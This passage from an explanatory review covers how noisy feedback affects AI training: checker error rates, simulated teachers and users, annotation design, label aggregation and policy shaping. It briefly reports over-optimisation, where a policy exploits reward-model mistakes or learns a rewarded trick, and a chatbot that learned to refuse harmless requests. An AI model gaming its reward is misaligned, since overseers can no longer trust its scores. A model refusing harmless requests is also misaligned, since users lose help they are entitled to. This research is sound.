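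A checker has a false-positive rate, FP, at which it accepts wrong answers, and a false-negative rate, FN, at which it rejects correct ones. If these rates are the same for all answers, the average reward is FP for a wrong answer and 1 − FN for a correct one. The difference is

J = 1 − FP − FN

If both rates equal ε, J is 1 − 2ε, the same factor that random flips apply to preference labels. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) estimates the two rates for two reward models used as maths checkers. The estimates are 22% and 32% for one model, which gives a J of 0.46, and 2% and 39% for the other, which gives 0.59.

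When J is positive, correct answers still receive higher rewards on average, so learning should slow down but not reverse. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review, reports an experiment that fits this. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on a set of maths problems even though the rewards for 40% of the training questions were reversed. With clean rewards it reached 75.9%. But Llama 3.1 8B collapsed when 30% of the rewards were reversed, where J is still 0.4.

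Errors also do less harm when they affect every answer to a question than when they affect individual answers. Reversing the rewards for all answers to a question, for up to 15% of questions, lowered scores by less than 2 points, while reversing the rewards for 10% of individual answers lowered them by 3.0 to 4.7. This is probably because GRPO, the usual training algorithm, compares each answer with others to the same question. If all the answers are correct and the checker rejects them all, there is no difference to learn from, but if the checker rejects only one, the policy learns to avoid a correct answer.

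GRPO rescales the rewards within each group, so shrinking them all by the same factor doesn't change the update. Smaller gaps between rewards, which can weaken a policy trained with a fixed penalty, are therefore less of a problem with GRPO, although errors can still make a correct answer look worse than a wrong one.

*Checking the Checkers* reports that, in code generation, false positives did more harm than false negatives at the same value of J. A plausible explanation from Cai and colleagues is that rejecting correct answers deprives the policy of useful examples, while accepting wrong ones can teach it a trick that it then repeats.

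### Tolerance that depends on the model

Some models tolerate so much noise that they may not be learning much from the rewards. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) found that errors in up to 30% of the reward labels made little difference in most tests. Qwen models kept their gains in maths and science with up to 70% of labels corrupted, but did worse on graph problems once corruption reached 50%. Llama did worse in maths and science from 50% too. The corrupted labels were probably wrong reference answers, which reward a wrong answer only if it matches the reference. Reversing 70% of the rewards would have done more harm, because it would have taught the models to prefer wrong answers.

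Llama fitted the corrupted labels almost as fast as the clean ones, which the paper attributes to memorisation. Its training reward was therefore a poor indicator of bad labels. Combinations of model and subject whose training rewards levelled off quickly tended to be less robust.

Qwen's tolerance may have another cause. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) discusses earlier findings that Qwen2.5-Math improved on standard tests even when its rewards were random or deliberately wrong. The paper links the gains to test problems the model had already memorised, which the training somehow helped it recall. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that noisy rewards work better when a model already suits the task. A high score after noisy training is therefore weak evidence that the model learned from the rewards, unless researchers also train the model on random rewards for comparison.

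Even a Qwen model can get worse at maths when errors in its rewards depend on the form of an answer. Cai and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with a checker that accepted 20% of wrong answers. It rejected 5% of correct answers in a standard format and 45% of those in a riskier format, such as a decimal. Training lowered the model's average score on six maths tests from 20.3% to 17.6%. Correct answers in the riskier format still earned a reward 55% of the time, compared with 20% for wrong answers, so the average rewards alone don't explain the fall. Two methods of correcting for the noise raised the score to 31.2% and 31.9%, though they also changed how the rewards entered the training update.

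## How well do scripted teachers and simulated users stand in for people?

Scripted teachers and simulated users are better for comparing learning methods than for predicting how a finished system will perform with people. Four ways of training a chatbot ranked in the same order with simulated labels as with human labels. But a customer-service agent that succeeded in 63.6% of its conversations with people succeeded in up to 77.8% with simulated customers.

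The simplest stand-in is an oracle labeller, which never makes a mistake. Researchers have tried to make it more realistic by adding human-like faults, and their results depend heavily on which faults they add.

### Five faults, one at a time

For their B-Pref benchmark, Lee and colleagues wrote a scripted teacher with adjustable faults. The program knows the true reward and compares two clips, A and B, as follows:

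1. If both clips earned less than a threshold, it skips the pair.
2. If their rewards differ by less than a second threshold, it calls a tie.
3. Otherwise, it picks A with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−β(R_A − R_B))).
4. It then reverses its choice with probability ε.

In the third step, R is the clip's reward with more weight on recent moments. For a clip of H steps that earns r_t at step t,

R = Σ γ^(H−t) r_t, summed from t = 1 to H

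This teacher is an oracle when β is infinite, γ is 1 and the other settings are zero. Lee and colleagues changed one setting at a time to see the effect of each fault.

When β is 1, the teacher chooses almost at random between clips with similar rewards. It picks the better clip 52% of the time when the rewards differ by 0.1 and 99% of the time when they differ by 5. Its labels are therefore nearly random early in training, when most clips earn almost nothing. The error rate also depends on the units of the reward, so the same β can produce many more errors on one task than on another.

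Setting ε to 0.1 reverses one label in ten, however obvious the right answer is.

Setting γ to 0.9 makes the teacher give more weight to later rewards. A reward ten steps before the end of a clip counts for only 35% of its value, and in a 50-step clip the last ten steps carry 65% of the total weight. This error is systematic, so if two robots earn the same total, the teacher always prefers the one that starts badly and finishes well.

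The thresholds for skips and ties rise as the learner improves, because both are a tenth of what the current policy earns on average over the length of a clip. If that average is 25 points, both thresholds are 2.5, so the teacher calls a tie between clips worth 20 and 22 and skips a pair worth 1 and 2.

Lee and colleagues tested two algorithms, PEBBLE and PrefPPO, on two walking robots and two robot-arm tasks. Both learned fairly well from teachers that skipped pairs or called ties, but they often did badly when a β of 1 or an ε of 0.1 allowed the teacher to give wrong labels. On the four-legged robot, the harder of the two walking tasks, skips and ties worked even better than the oracle's labels. This supports Metcalf and colleagues' later suggestion that people's ties helped their simulated walker early in training.

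*Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Kethireddy and Das, 2026) tested PEBBLE with higher rates of random flips. The table gives PEBBLE's average final score over five runs on three simulated robots.

| Labels flipped | Two-legged walker | Running "cheetah" | Four-legged robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 864 | 635 | 268 |
| 20% | 563 | 584 | 175 |
| 30% | 535 | 466 | 130 |
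| 40% | 127 | 234 | 98 |

The walker lost about a third of its score between 10% and 20%, while Gao and colleagues' language models lost little over the same range. The walker may have lost more because it learned from only 1,000 labels. Individual runs varied widely, so the exact shape of the decline is uncertain.

### Mistakes that depend on the clips

Random flips are equally likely for every pair, but people make more mistakes on some pairs than on others. Li and colleagues call errors that depend on what the clips show feature-dependent noise. For example, a teacher might reverse a label with probability

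N(A, B) = min(1, 1 / d²)

where d is the distance between the two clips' recorded positions and movements. The teacher then errs on 25% of pairs at a distance of 2 and on 4% at a distance of 5.

The researchers compared several error patterns at the same overall rates, from 10% to 40%. One pattern concentrated the flipped labels on similar clips. Another concentrated them on pairs that differed greatly in the size of one feature, such as the torques at a robot's joints, because violent movements can make clips hard to judge. A third flipped the labels of pairs to which the learner's current reward model gave the closest scores. They also tried mixtures of these.

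They were mainly testing RIME, a 2024 method for removing noise. RIME compares each label with the reward model's prediction, keeps those that fit, and discards or reverses suspicious ones. The next table compares RIME's final scores with those of PEBBLE, which has no noise removal, when 20% of labels were wrong. In the hammer task, a robot arm drives in a nail.

| Where the errors fall | Hammer, RIME | Hammer, PEBBLE | Cheetah, RIME | Cheetah, PEBBLE | Four legs, RIME | Four legs, PEBBLE |
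|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anywhere | 2,616 | 1,608 | 555 | 584 | 328 | 175 |
| Large feature differences | 2,798 | 1,610 | 594 | 534 | 419 | 202 |
| Similar clips | 1,066 | 2,023 | 568 | 539 | 278 | 160 |
| Close predicted scores | 1,212 | 1,811 | 455 | 488 | 340 | 206 |
| Similar clips and close scores | 954 | 2,129 | 508 | 634 | 231 | 227 |

On the hammer task, RIME scored about 1,000 points more than PEBBLE when the errors could fall anywhere, but almost 1,200 fewer when they fell on similar clips with close scores. On the four-legged robot, the same change in errors removed nearly all of RIME's advantage. The individual differences are uncertain, especially on the hammer task, because each result comes from only five runs and the runs varied widely.

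RIME's filter probably fails because wrong labels on close pairs have nearly the same loss as correct ones. If the reward model scores A three points above B, a label preferring A has a loss of 0.05 and a label preferring B has a loss of 3.05, so an error is easy to spot. If the gap is 0.1, the losses are 0.64 and 0.74. The filter then has almost no basis for telling correct labels from wrong ones, and it may discard or reverse good labels.

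Li and colleagues report that RIME failed to come first in most settings, which makes it look worse than it was. They compared it with three methods that have no noise removal, and four equally good methods would each miss first place 75% of the time. Against PEBBLE alone, RIME had the higher final score in 54 of the 84 settings with feature-dependent noise on the three robots in the first table. It did badly mainly on the cheetah, where it beat PEBBLE in 10 of 28 settings.

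A claim that a method tolerates 30% noise is of little use without a description of where the errors fall. RIME's reputation for tolerating noise came from tests that flipped labels uniformly at random, which couldn't have revealed its weakness on the hammer task.

The noise rate can also make a teacher look worse than it is. Li and colleagues used Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small model that can interpret images, to judge which of two pictures showed a pole closer to upright. It was wrong 45.8% of the time, yet the policy trained on its labels scored −201, while a policy trained on labels flipped uniformly at random at the same rate scored −2,237 (closer to zero is better). Most of the model's mistakes were on pairs of nearly identical pictures, where choosing the worse one does little harm.

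None of these experiments shows which pattern people follow. Errors on pairs with close predicted scores are especially artificial, because a person labelling clips can't see the reward model's predictions. Li and colleagues leave user studies for future work.

### Thirteen simulated annotators

Language models can stand in for people on tasks where nobody can write a reward function. In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) built a pool of 13 simulated annotators to compare chatbot answers by giving several commercial models different instructions and examples. To imitate a person's own inconsistency, they also reversed 25% of the training labels at random. A thousand simulated labels cost $6, about a fiftieth of the price of human labels.

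Without the added flips, the pool matched the majority vote of three people 65% of the time, about as often as another person did (66%). GPT-4 with a single set of instructions did just as well, but the two simulations had different effects on training.

The difference appeared when Dubois and colleagues optimised policies more strongly. With human labels, further optimisation first improved the chatbot's answers and then made them worse, even as the reward model's scores kept rising. This is over-optimisation, in which a policy exploits the reward model's mistakes. Training on labels from the pool with added label flips reproduced the effect, but training on labels from the single GPT-4 annotator did not. A researcher who used only GPT-4's labels would have concluded that much more optimisation was safe.

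Dubois and colleagues measured each teacher's variability by how often one label differed from the majority of three others. The rate was 35% for people, 43% for the pool with flips and 10% for GPT-4. Over-optimisation was strongest when they combined the flips with the 13 annotators, but it also seemed to occur with the flips alone. It therefore required some extra variability, which random flips were probably enough to supply.

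The random flips left these reward models with more errors because they were trained on 10,000 pairs. With unlimited data, the flips wouldn't change which answer a reward model scores higher. Some methods then searched hard for high scores. One generated 1,024 answers to each prompt and kept the one the reward model scored highest. The more answers it searches, the more likely it is to find one whose score is high by mistake.

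The simulation also has systematic errors. The simulated annotators preferred longer answers and lists, as people did, but they also favoured the first answer and answers from the model they were built on. The researchers randomised the order of the answers to control for the bias towards the first one. Flipping some of a language model's labels can't reproduce biases that only people have or remove those that only the model has.

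### Customers who are too helpful

Simulated users can mislead researchers even when the teacher is reliable. Few studies had compared simulated users directly with real ones when Wang, Geng and colleagues (2025) wrote *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations*. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared 451 people with 31 language models in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*. Both groups played customers in 165 airline and shopping tasks from τ-bench, a standard test of customer-service agents. The agent was the same throughout, so any difference came from the customers.

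The table compares people's messages with those from GPT-4o, one of the simulators. A program classified the messages by searching for words and patterns, so the percentages are approximate.

| Type of message | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Polite | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Expresses uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Changes approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

A typical person might start by asking for help with a return and giving a first name. A simulator often gives a full name, email address, order number and date in its first message, so the agent doesn't have to ask for them. People were also more likely to blame the agent when something went wrong, while simulators politely suggested another way to proceed.

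The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and more often with most of the general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8%. Zhou and colleagues attribute this gap to the simulators cooperating and giving complete information. But they didn't vary these behaviors one at a time, so they can't say how much each contributed. Some of the gap may also come from people forgetting details of their assigned roles, since a task counted as successful only if the final database entries were exactly right.

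Four models that other researchers had fine-tuned to imitate users or human conversation produced lower success rates than people did. Zhou and colleagues don't think the lower rates make these models more realistic. They suspect that all four had trouble following complicated instructions, and one sometimes introduced itself as the customer-service agent.

A simulator can get the success rate nearly right without behaving like a person. Zhou and colleagues sorted the tasks into five levels of difficulty and averaged the gaps in success rate between people and each simulator, weighting each level by its number of tasks. GPT-4o's average gap was 9.6 points, close to the 8.1 points between different groups of people. But its communication style scored 31.5 out of 100 for similarity to people's, compared with 87.4 between groups of people.

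*Lost in Simulation* (2026) found a larger gap on the same kind of measure, 15.1 points for American participants. It also found that replacing Claude Sonnet 3.7 with Sonnet 4.5 as the simulated customer changed the same agent's success rate by nearly nine points. A difference of that size between two agents could therefore come from the simulators if researchers tested the agents with different ones.

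Better instructions may not solve the problem. Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to behave more like the people in their study and tried it on 50 tasks. Some of its habits became more human, but its overall similarity score fell from 70.9 to 64.6, and the average gap in success rates grew from 18 to 29 points.

Simulated users also rate agents more generously than people do. When GPT-5.1 rated the conversations, its average score for how human the agent seemed was higher than people's by 55% of the rating scale. The results of τ-bench's scripted scoring rule also differed from people's ratings. People considered 70.6% of the conversations it marked as failures to be successful, and 33% of those it marked as passes to be unsuccessful or only partly successful. People may be wrong in some of these cases, because a customer can't see whether the agent entered the booking correctly. But the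 rule also can't distinguish an agent that correctly refuses a forbidden request from one that completes the task.

### Choosing a stand-in for the job

A simulated teacher can work well for comparing algorithms. Dubois and colleagues trained chatbots with four methods, using both human and simulated preferences, and the methods ranked in the same order either way. Across all the systems they evaluated, including existing ones such as GPT-4, the rank correlation between the simulated and human results was 0.98. Some of that agreement is easy to achieve, since almost any judge would rank GPT-4 above an untrained 7-billion-parameter model. Among only the systems the researchers trained themselves, the correlation was 0.94.

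The best settings for each method didn't transfer as well. The right penalty for moving away from the original model differed between human and simulated labels. A designer can use a simulation to choose a method, but should tune it again on human data. The reversal on the hammer task is also a reason to compare methods under several patterns of error before choosing one.

The most realistic teacher may be a poor choice for early training. Dubois and colleagues had people compare their chatbots' answers with those of Davinci003, an older OpenAI model.

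| Source of preference labels | Preferred to Davinci003 |
|---|---|
| None (the starting model) | 44% |
| 13 simulated annotators with flips | 43% |
| One consistent GPT-4 annotator | 50% |
| People | 55% |

Training on the realistic simulated labels did not improve the chatbot in people's judgement, while training on GPT-4's consistent labels produced about half the gain that human labels did. Flipping some labels helps researchers study over-optimisation, but it damages the data when the aim is to train a good model. Human labels gave the best result, although their five-point lead over GPT-4's labels is only about twice its standard error. Crowd workers supplied both the human training labels and the final judgements, which may have favoured the chatbot trained on human labels.

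Neither scripted nor simulated users can replace people for predicting how an agent will perform after release. In Cordier and colleagues' volunteer trial, a script and its clone performed almost equally well with a simulated user, but people's satisfaction with them differed by 43 points. Zhou and colleagues recommend testing agents broadly with simulators, then having people repeat a smaller set of tasks that covers every domain and includes easy and hard cases. If the agents rank differently with people, the simulated result was specific to the simulator.

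## How can designers gather more consistent human data?

Designers can make human data more consistent by asking clearer questions and showing people what a useful demonstration looks like. Experiments support both approaches, though most are small. Paying several people to label the same item helps less often than one might expect, and removing people who disagree with the rest can do harm.

### What exactly is the question?

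A gap in the instructions can produce systematic error, as with the OpenAI chatbot that learned to refuse harmless requests. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) looked at pairs of answers on which annotators disagreed. The annotators differed over the length and organisation of answers, and over when and how a chatbot should refuse. A written rule can settle points like these, but it replaces the annotators' preferences with the designer's. It therefore suits a company with a house style better than a project to learn what people want.

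Even a one-line question can be read in two ways. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, showed people pairs of clips of a delivery vehicle that lost a point per move, gained a point per coin and earned 50 for reaching its goal. People could take "Which path do you prefer?" to mean which clip earned more points, as the usual reward model assumes, or which clip had less regret, meaning fewer points lost through bad decisions. A clip in which the vehicle collects coins while driving away from the goal may have both more points and more regret than the other clip.

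The researchers changed only the wording of the question, with nine people per version. Asking which path had "better immediate outcomes" moved the labels towards total points, a small but statistically significant shift. Asking which reflected "better decision-making" moved them towards regret, but that shift was not statistically significant. Reward functions learned from the labels led to near-optimal driving more often with either new wording than with the neutral question. The significance tests appear to treat each label as a separate observation, which overstates the evidence from so few people.

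Teaching people to calculate the points or the regret changed their labels much more, with ten people per group. But more regular labels didn't always lead to a better learned reward function. Training in regret improved it, while training in total points made it worse, apparently because totals from short clips don't determine the true reward well. When people moved to an unfamiliar game after the training, only those trained in total points still followed the rule they had been taught significantly more than untrained people did. The regret group reported more trouble concentrating.

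Interfaces can also make comparisons easier. *DxHF* (2025) describes a tool that splits two chatbot answers into separate claims, colours the important ones and links related claims. In a test with 160 people, agreement with the reference labels rose from 61.6% to 66.3%, and each comparison took 18 seconds longer. If the errors are random flips, each label carries about twice as much signal by the (1 − 2ε)² measure, so the tool yields more signal per hour of annotation whenever an ordinary comparison takes more than about 19 seconds. However, the test used only ten comparison tasks, and a language model chose what to highlight, which could bias all the annotators in the same direction.

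### Ties, doubts and strong preferences

Designers disagree about whether to let annotators call two answers a tie. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) notes that guidelines usually rule ties out. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) did so in *HelpSteer2-Preference* to stop annotators from avoiding a choice, although annotators could still reject both answers as invalid. Forcing a choice revealed a consistent preference in 45.5% of cases where two answers had equal helpfulness ratings.

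*Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) argues that forcing people to choose between answers they consider equal distorts the estimate of how strong preferences are. Suppose 40% of people prefer answer A, 20% prefer B and 40% see no difference. If the undecided have to choose and split evenly, A gets 60% of the labels, and the Bradley-Terry formula gives a gap of ln(60/40), or 0.41, between the answers' scores. Counting only the people who had a preference gives a gap of ln(40/20), or 0.69.

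"Cannot tell" needs its own button. A tie is evidence that two scores should be close, whereas a person who can't follow the clips has given no evidence about them. Ou, Mayer and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Opinion Measurement Interfaces for Human-in-the-Loop Optimization*, included an "I don't know" option in all six interfaces they compared with 360 people. They recommend having people rank several options in a list and show how far apart they are. (They wrote the paper in 2022 and published it four years later.)

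Asking annotators how strongly they prefer an answer helps only if the training method uses their ratings well. Wang and colleagues had annotators mark the better answer as slightly better (1), better (2) or much better (3). A reward model trained without these ratings scored 91.5% on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models. Multiplying each pair's loss by its rating raised the score to 92.7%, but requiring a larger gap between the two answers' rewards when the preference was stronger gave 91.5%, the same as without the ratings.

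Designers can also infer how strong a preference is without asking annotators to rate it. In *ResponseRank* (2025), using agreement between annotators as a measure of strength improved a reward model's RewardBench score by 3 points. Response time was not useful, perhaps because annotators were also filling in justifications.

### Showing demonstrators what fits

Demonstrators can all be skilled and still confuse a learner by doing the task in different ways. Gandhi, Karamcheti and colleagues (2022), in *Eliciting Compatible Demonstrations for Multi-Human Imitation Learning*, tried to prevent this while people were still recording. They trained five networks on one proficient person's demonstrations and used them to score every step of a newcomer's:

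compatibility = 1 − min((predicted action − person's action)² / λ, 1)

With λ at 0.4, a squared difference of 0.1 scores 0.75, and one of 0.4 or more scores 0. If the five networks' predictions differ by more than a set threshold, the situation counts as new and any action scores 1. People therefore have to conform to the policy only where it is confident.

The newcomer's session went as follows:

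1. The program showed five examples of the first person's style.
2. The newcomer demonstrated the task, with a green or red light for each action.
3. If the number of steps scoring zero exceeded 5% of the demonstration's length, the program rejected it.
4. After a rejection, the program replayed the three worst stretches beside a similar demonstration by the first person, and the newcomer tried again.

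The researchers added each newcomer's demonstrations to the originals and retrained the policy. The table gives average success rates.

| Task | Newcomers | Demonstrations each | Original policy | With unguided additions | With guided additions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitting a round nut (simulated) | 16 | 10 | 13.3% | 9.6% | 15.7% |
| Putting a hammer in a drawer (simulated) | 4 | 5 | 24.7% | 20.8% | 31.8% |
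| Sliding an egg onto a plate (real robot) | 4 | 5 | 60% | 30% | 85% |

On the real robot, five guided demonstrations raised the success rate by 25 percentage points, while five unguided ones halved it. The original demonstrator tilted the pan forwards, but some people tipped it sideways. One policy trained on the mixture moved sideways and then forwards before failing.

Removing incompatible steps from the unguided simulated data after collection barely helped, with success rates of 9.7% on the nut task and 22.0% on the hammer task, so the benefit of guidance came mainly from people changing what they did. Practice may explain part of that benefit, because in the hammer and egg tasks the same four people always gave their unguided demonstrations first. The gains over the original policy were also much smaller in simulation, at 2.4 points for the nut and 7.1 for the hammer.

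The learner matters too. These networks predicted a single action by minimising squared error, which averages different routes. Gandhi and colleagues also tried networks that could represent a mixture of actions, but adding the least compatible person's demonstrations still lowered success on both simulated tasks. In Mandlekar and colleagues' study, the policies that performed well with data from six operators were trained on 300 demonstrations.

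The method treats the first demonstrator's style as correct. This is harmless if the order of two movements doesn't matter, but Gandhi and colleagues acknowledge that it fails when users have real, conflicting preferences about how to do the task.

### Three votes or three new items?

A designer who can afford 3,000 labels could have three people label each of 1,000 pairs, or one person label each of 3,000. Suppose ε is 20% and errors are independent. A majority of three is wrong if two or three people are wrong:

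3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.104

A majority vote over three labels nearly halves the error rate, from 20% to 10.4%. But it also reduces the total signal, measured as (1 − 2ε)² per label, where ε is the error rate. One majority label carries (1 − 0.208)², or 0.63, while three single labels on different pairs carry 3 × 0.36, or 1.08. The larger, noisier dataset therefore carries about 70% more signal.

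The result holds at any noise rate below 50%. Even when labels are close to random, a majority of three is worth only three quarters as much as three single labels. One reason is that when the vote splits 2–1, the majority is wrong 20% of the time, just like a single label, so the designer collects three answers but learns only as much as from one.

Khetan, Lipton and Anandkumar (2017), in *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data*, proved a similar result for two-way classification. If workers are right at least 82.5% of the time, labelling each item once is the best use of a fixed budget for their algorithm. Labelling once also worked best in experiments with much less accurate workers. In one, the average worker was right only 28% of the time, because a fifth of the simulated workers were always right and the rest guessed among ten kinds of image.

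Repetition can win when items are expensive. If a new item costs as much as c labels, the two plans break even at ε = 20% when

0.36 / (c + 1) = 0.63 / (c + 3)

which gives a c of about 1.7. A pair of chatbot answers costs almost nothing to generate, but a robot trial or a recorded medical consultation may cost far more than two labels.

Designers also need repeated labels to measure how reliable people are, and these labels are valuable in evaluation sets. With 20% of test labels flipped, two models with true accuracies of 90% and 80% would score 74% and 68%, reducing the difference from ten points to six. Majority labels would raise it to about eight. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) uses simulations based on real datasets to study how many labels such comparisons need, and recommends that creators of evaluation sets consider using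 more annotators per item.

Designers can get the same majority label as three votes by asking a third person only when the first two disagree, which takes an average of 2.32 labels per item. More selective methods choose the items where another opinion would help most. *ActiveLab* (2023) found that adaptive relabelling did at least as well as labelling only new items, even when new items were plentiful, and that its advantage grew as annotators became noisier. *Deep Active Re-Labeling* (2026) reports that targeted checks work better than random ones.

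### Weighing three annotators

A majority vote gives a careful person and a careless one the same weight. The Dawid-Skene method, published in 1979, estimates weights without an answer key:

1. Guess the true labels, usually by majority vote.
2. Estimate each person's error rates by comparing their labels with the guesses.
3. Recalculate the probability of each true label, giving more weight to people with lower error rates.
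4. Repeat the second and third steps until the estimates stop changing.

Suppose Mara, Piet and Lena each compare the same 100 pairs of answers. They all agree on 53. Lena alone disagrees on 28, Piet alone on 11 and Mara alone on 8. If we count the majority's choice as right, Mara is right 92 times, Piet 89 and Lena 72.

Now take a pair where Mara chose the left answer and the others chose the right. If left and right are equally likely to be better, the odds that Mara is correct are

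(0.92 / 0.08) × (0.11 / 0.89) × (0.28 / 0.72) = 0.55

or a probability of 36%. The majority still wins, but not with certainty. The next round therefore gives Mara partial credit for those eight pairs and lowers the estimates for Piet and Lena, who voted against her.

| Stage | Mara's accuracy | Piet's | Lena's | Chance that Mara is right when alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 92% | 89% | 72% | 36% |
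| After one update | 92% | 88% | 67% | 43% |
| Final estimates | 94% | 85% | 66% | 61% |

By the end, Mara's single vote outweighs the other two. The full method estimates a separate error rate for each true label, so it can represent a person who often calls harmless answers harmful but rarely makes the opposite mistake.

In practice, Dawid-Skene may improve only slightly on majority voting. On crowdsourced image labels with about nine workers per image, Khetan and colleagues report an F1 score of 0.447 for a model trained on Dawid-Skene labels and 0.433 for one trained on majority votes, compared with 0.512 for correct labels. With only one label per item, Dawid-Skene can't compare workers' labels, so it estimates that every worker is perfect. Their own algorithm avoids this problem by comparing each worker's labels with the predictions of a model trained on everyone's labels, and it scored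 0.451.

A more serious weakness is that Dawid-Skene assumes each item has one true answer and annotators make mistakes independently. If Piet and Lena both favour long answers, the method counts their shared bias as accuracy and gives Mara the low weight. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) applies the same general idea to language models, estimating annotators' reliability and inferring hidden true labels. Yet its introduction says that open-ended requests rarely have a single correct response.

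### Choosing whom to ask

Once a designer has estimates of each teacher's reliability, the program can use them to decide whom to ask next. *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (2023) presents a method for picking the most informative teacher at each step. In *Active teacher selection for reward learning* (2023), a learner that chose its teacher in a simulated recommendation task consistently got more reward than one assigned teachers at random, which typically failed to identify the best option.

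A less consistent teacher can be more informative than the most consistent one, because their occasional mistakes can show how far apart two options are. When the options are close in value, the more consistent teacher is more useful. Choosing the right teacher requires fairly accurate estimates of each person's rationality factor, β. A program that always sends questions to the same few experts will learn those experts' tastes.

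### What filtering throws away

There is a good case for removing some annotators. If 15% of the labels come from people who guess between two options, the dataset loses 28% of its signal by the (1 − 2ε)² measure. Filtering also makes agreement statistics look better. Wang and colleagues' annotators had a kappa of 0.489, weighted to penalise large disagreements more. Keeping the three most similar labels for each pair, and dropping the 10% of pairs where even those three were far apart, raised it to 0.843. Removing pairs with no overall preference raised it further to 0.878. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) also averages the three most similar scores.

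But selection can create agreement by itself. If five people toss coins to choose between two answers, at least three always match, so keeping the three most similar labels would give perfect agreement. The higher kappas are therefore weak evidence of careful judgment. Wang and colleagues trained a strong reward model on the filtered data, but their comparisons don't show whether the discarded pairs would have made it worse. Training on the pairs with the most agreement gave worse results than training on random pairs in two of three tasks with Metcalf and colleagues' walking robot.

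Filtering out unusual annotators may also remove the wrong people. Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Quality and Variation*, tested three common filters on two datasets in which earlier researchers had identified the spammers, people who answer without doing the task. Spammers made up 15% of annotators in a set of safety ratings and 19% in a survey of online workers. The filters often removed honest people with minority opinions instead. Once a filter had removed more than about 5% of annotators, the average label moved away from the honest annotators' average. In the survey, no filter separated spammers from honest workers more accurately than treating everyone as honest.

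The filters failed partly because they are designed to catch erratic answers. Most spammers' answers looked like anyone else's, and the spammers who stood out tended to give the same answer repeatedly. If 70% of items are harmless, a person who marks everything harmless is correct 70% of the time, which may be more often than a thoughtful dissenter agrees with the majority. Only two datasets had the information this study needed, so the 5% figure is a rough guide.

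When designers filter data, it matters which people they exclude as well as how many. Ghafouri and colleagues found that harm verdicts changed when they removed the less consistent annotators. A dataset maker interviewed for *A Taxonomy of Challenges to Curating Fair Datasets* (2024) described quality filters that discarded African-American and Hispanic-American vernacular. *The Consensus Trap* (2026), a critical review, reports that automatic filters have excluded LGBTQ+ people and older women from image data at higher rates than others.

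*ARTICLE* (2024) proposes judging annotators by whether their own answers are consistent. This would keep annotators who disagree with others but apply a stable standard. The test could also pass someone who gives the same answer to everything, so it needs control items whose known answers vary. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (2023) advises improving the guidelines to cover difficult cases before using filters. Designers can keep all the original labels, including any they exclude from training, with an anonymous code for each annotator, so that others can check whose answers the filter removed.

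## How can a learning algorithm allow for an inconsistent teacher?

An algorithm can give unreliable labels less weight, discard the ones that look wrong, or use people's answers only to decide where to explore. In experiments published between 2013 and 2026, most of these methods reduced the damage from random errors. Many of them need a reasonable guess at how often the teacher is wrong. Those that discard or reweight labels cannot detect an error that all the teachers share.

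### Trusting a teacher who is right 80% of the time

Policy shaping uses a person's verdicts directly as evidence about which action is best. Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, in *Policy Shaping* (2013), introduced the approach with Advise, the verdict-counting method, which gives an action this probability of being the best one:

C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ)

where C is the chance that a verdict is correct and Δ is the lead of "right" verdicts over "wrong" ones. The odds start out even, and each "right" multiplies them by C/(1 − C). If C is 0.8, the multiplier is 4, so a lead of three verdicts gives odds of 64 to 1, or 98%. If C is 0.6, the multiplier is 1.5, and the same lead gives only 77%. Reaching 98% would take a lead of ten. A less reliable teacher also builds a lead more slowly, so the number of verdicts needed rises from about five to about 50.

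The learner also learns from its own experience, and the algorithm multiplies the probabilities from that experience by those from the teacher's feedback. Suppose experience gives "turn right" a 30% chance of being best and "turn left" 70%, but the teacher has approved of turning right three times. With C at 0.8, the combined probability for turning right is 96%. With C at 0.6, it is 59%, so the learner's own experience still has a large effect on the result.

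Griffith and colleagues tested policy shaping on small versions of Pac-Man and Frogger, with a scripted teacher that commented on half the actions and was right 80% of the time. Policy shaping beat three rival methods in Frogger but came behind two of them in Pac-Man. The rivals turn each comment into bonus points, and the best number of points depends on the teacher. In Pac-Man, a bonus of 1,000 points helped with this teacher but did serious harm with one that was right 55% of the time. Policy shaping instead uses C, the probability that a comment is right, which is easier to set because a designer can estimate it from control items or with the Dawid-Skene method.

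Griffith and colleagues also gave the algorithm wrong values of C. When they set it to 0.55 for a teacher whose true value was 0.8, the learner did about as well as with no teacher. Setting it to 1.0, which treats every verdict as certain, sped up learning in both games. They warn that overestimating C can still lead to a worse policy, especially when feedback is rare, because later verdicts may not arrive to correct a mistake.

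Cederborg, Grover and colleagues (2015), in *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers*, tried the method with 26 volunteers, who judged moves in recorded Pac-Man games. The researchers set C to 0.7 for everyone. For comparison, a script judged the same moves against one winning policy. The table gives the learner's average score over 1,000 games on two boards.

| Teacher | First board | Second board |
|---|---|---|
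| None | 426 | 354 |
| Script | 444 | 372 |
| People | 462 | 413 |

People improved the score two to three times as much as the script did. The script criticised every move that differed from its own policy, including moves that would also have won, whereas people accepted several ways of winning. The human advantage therefore came from this tolerance, which a better script could also have. The study tried only one value of C, so it doesn't show how much the allowance for mistakes contributed.

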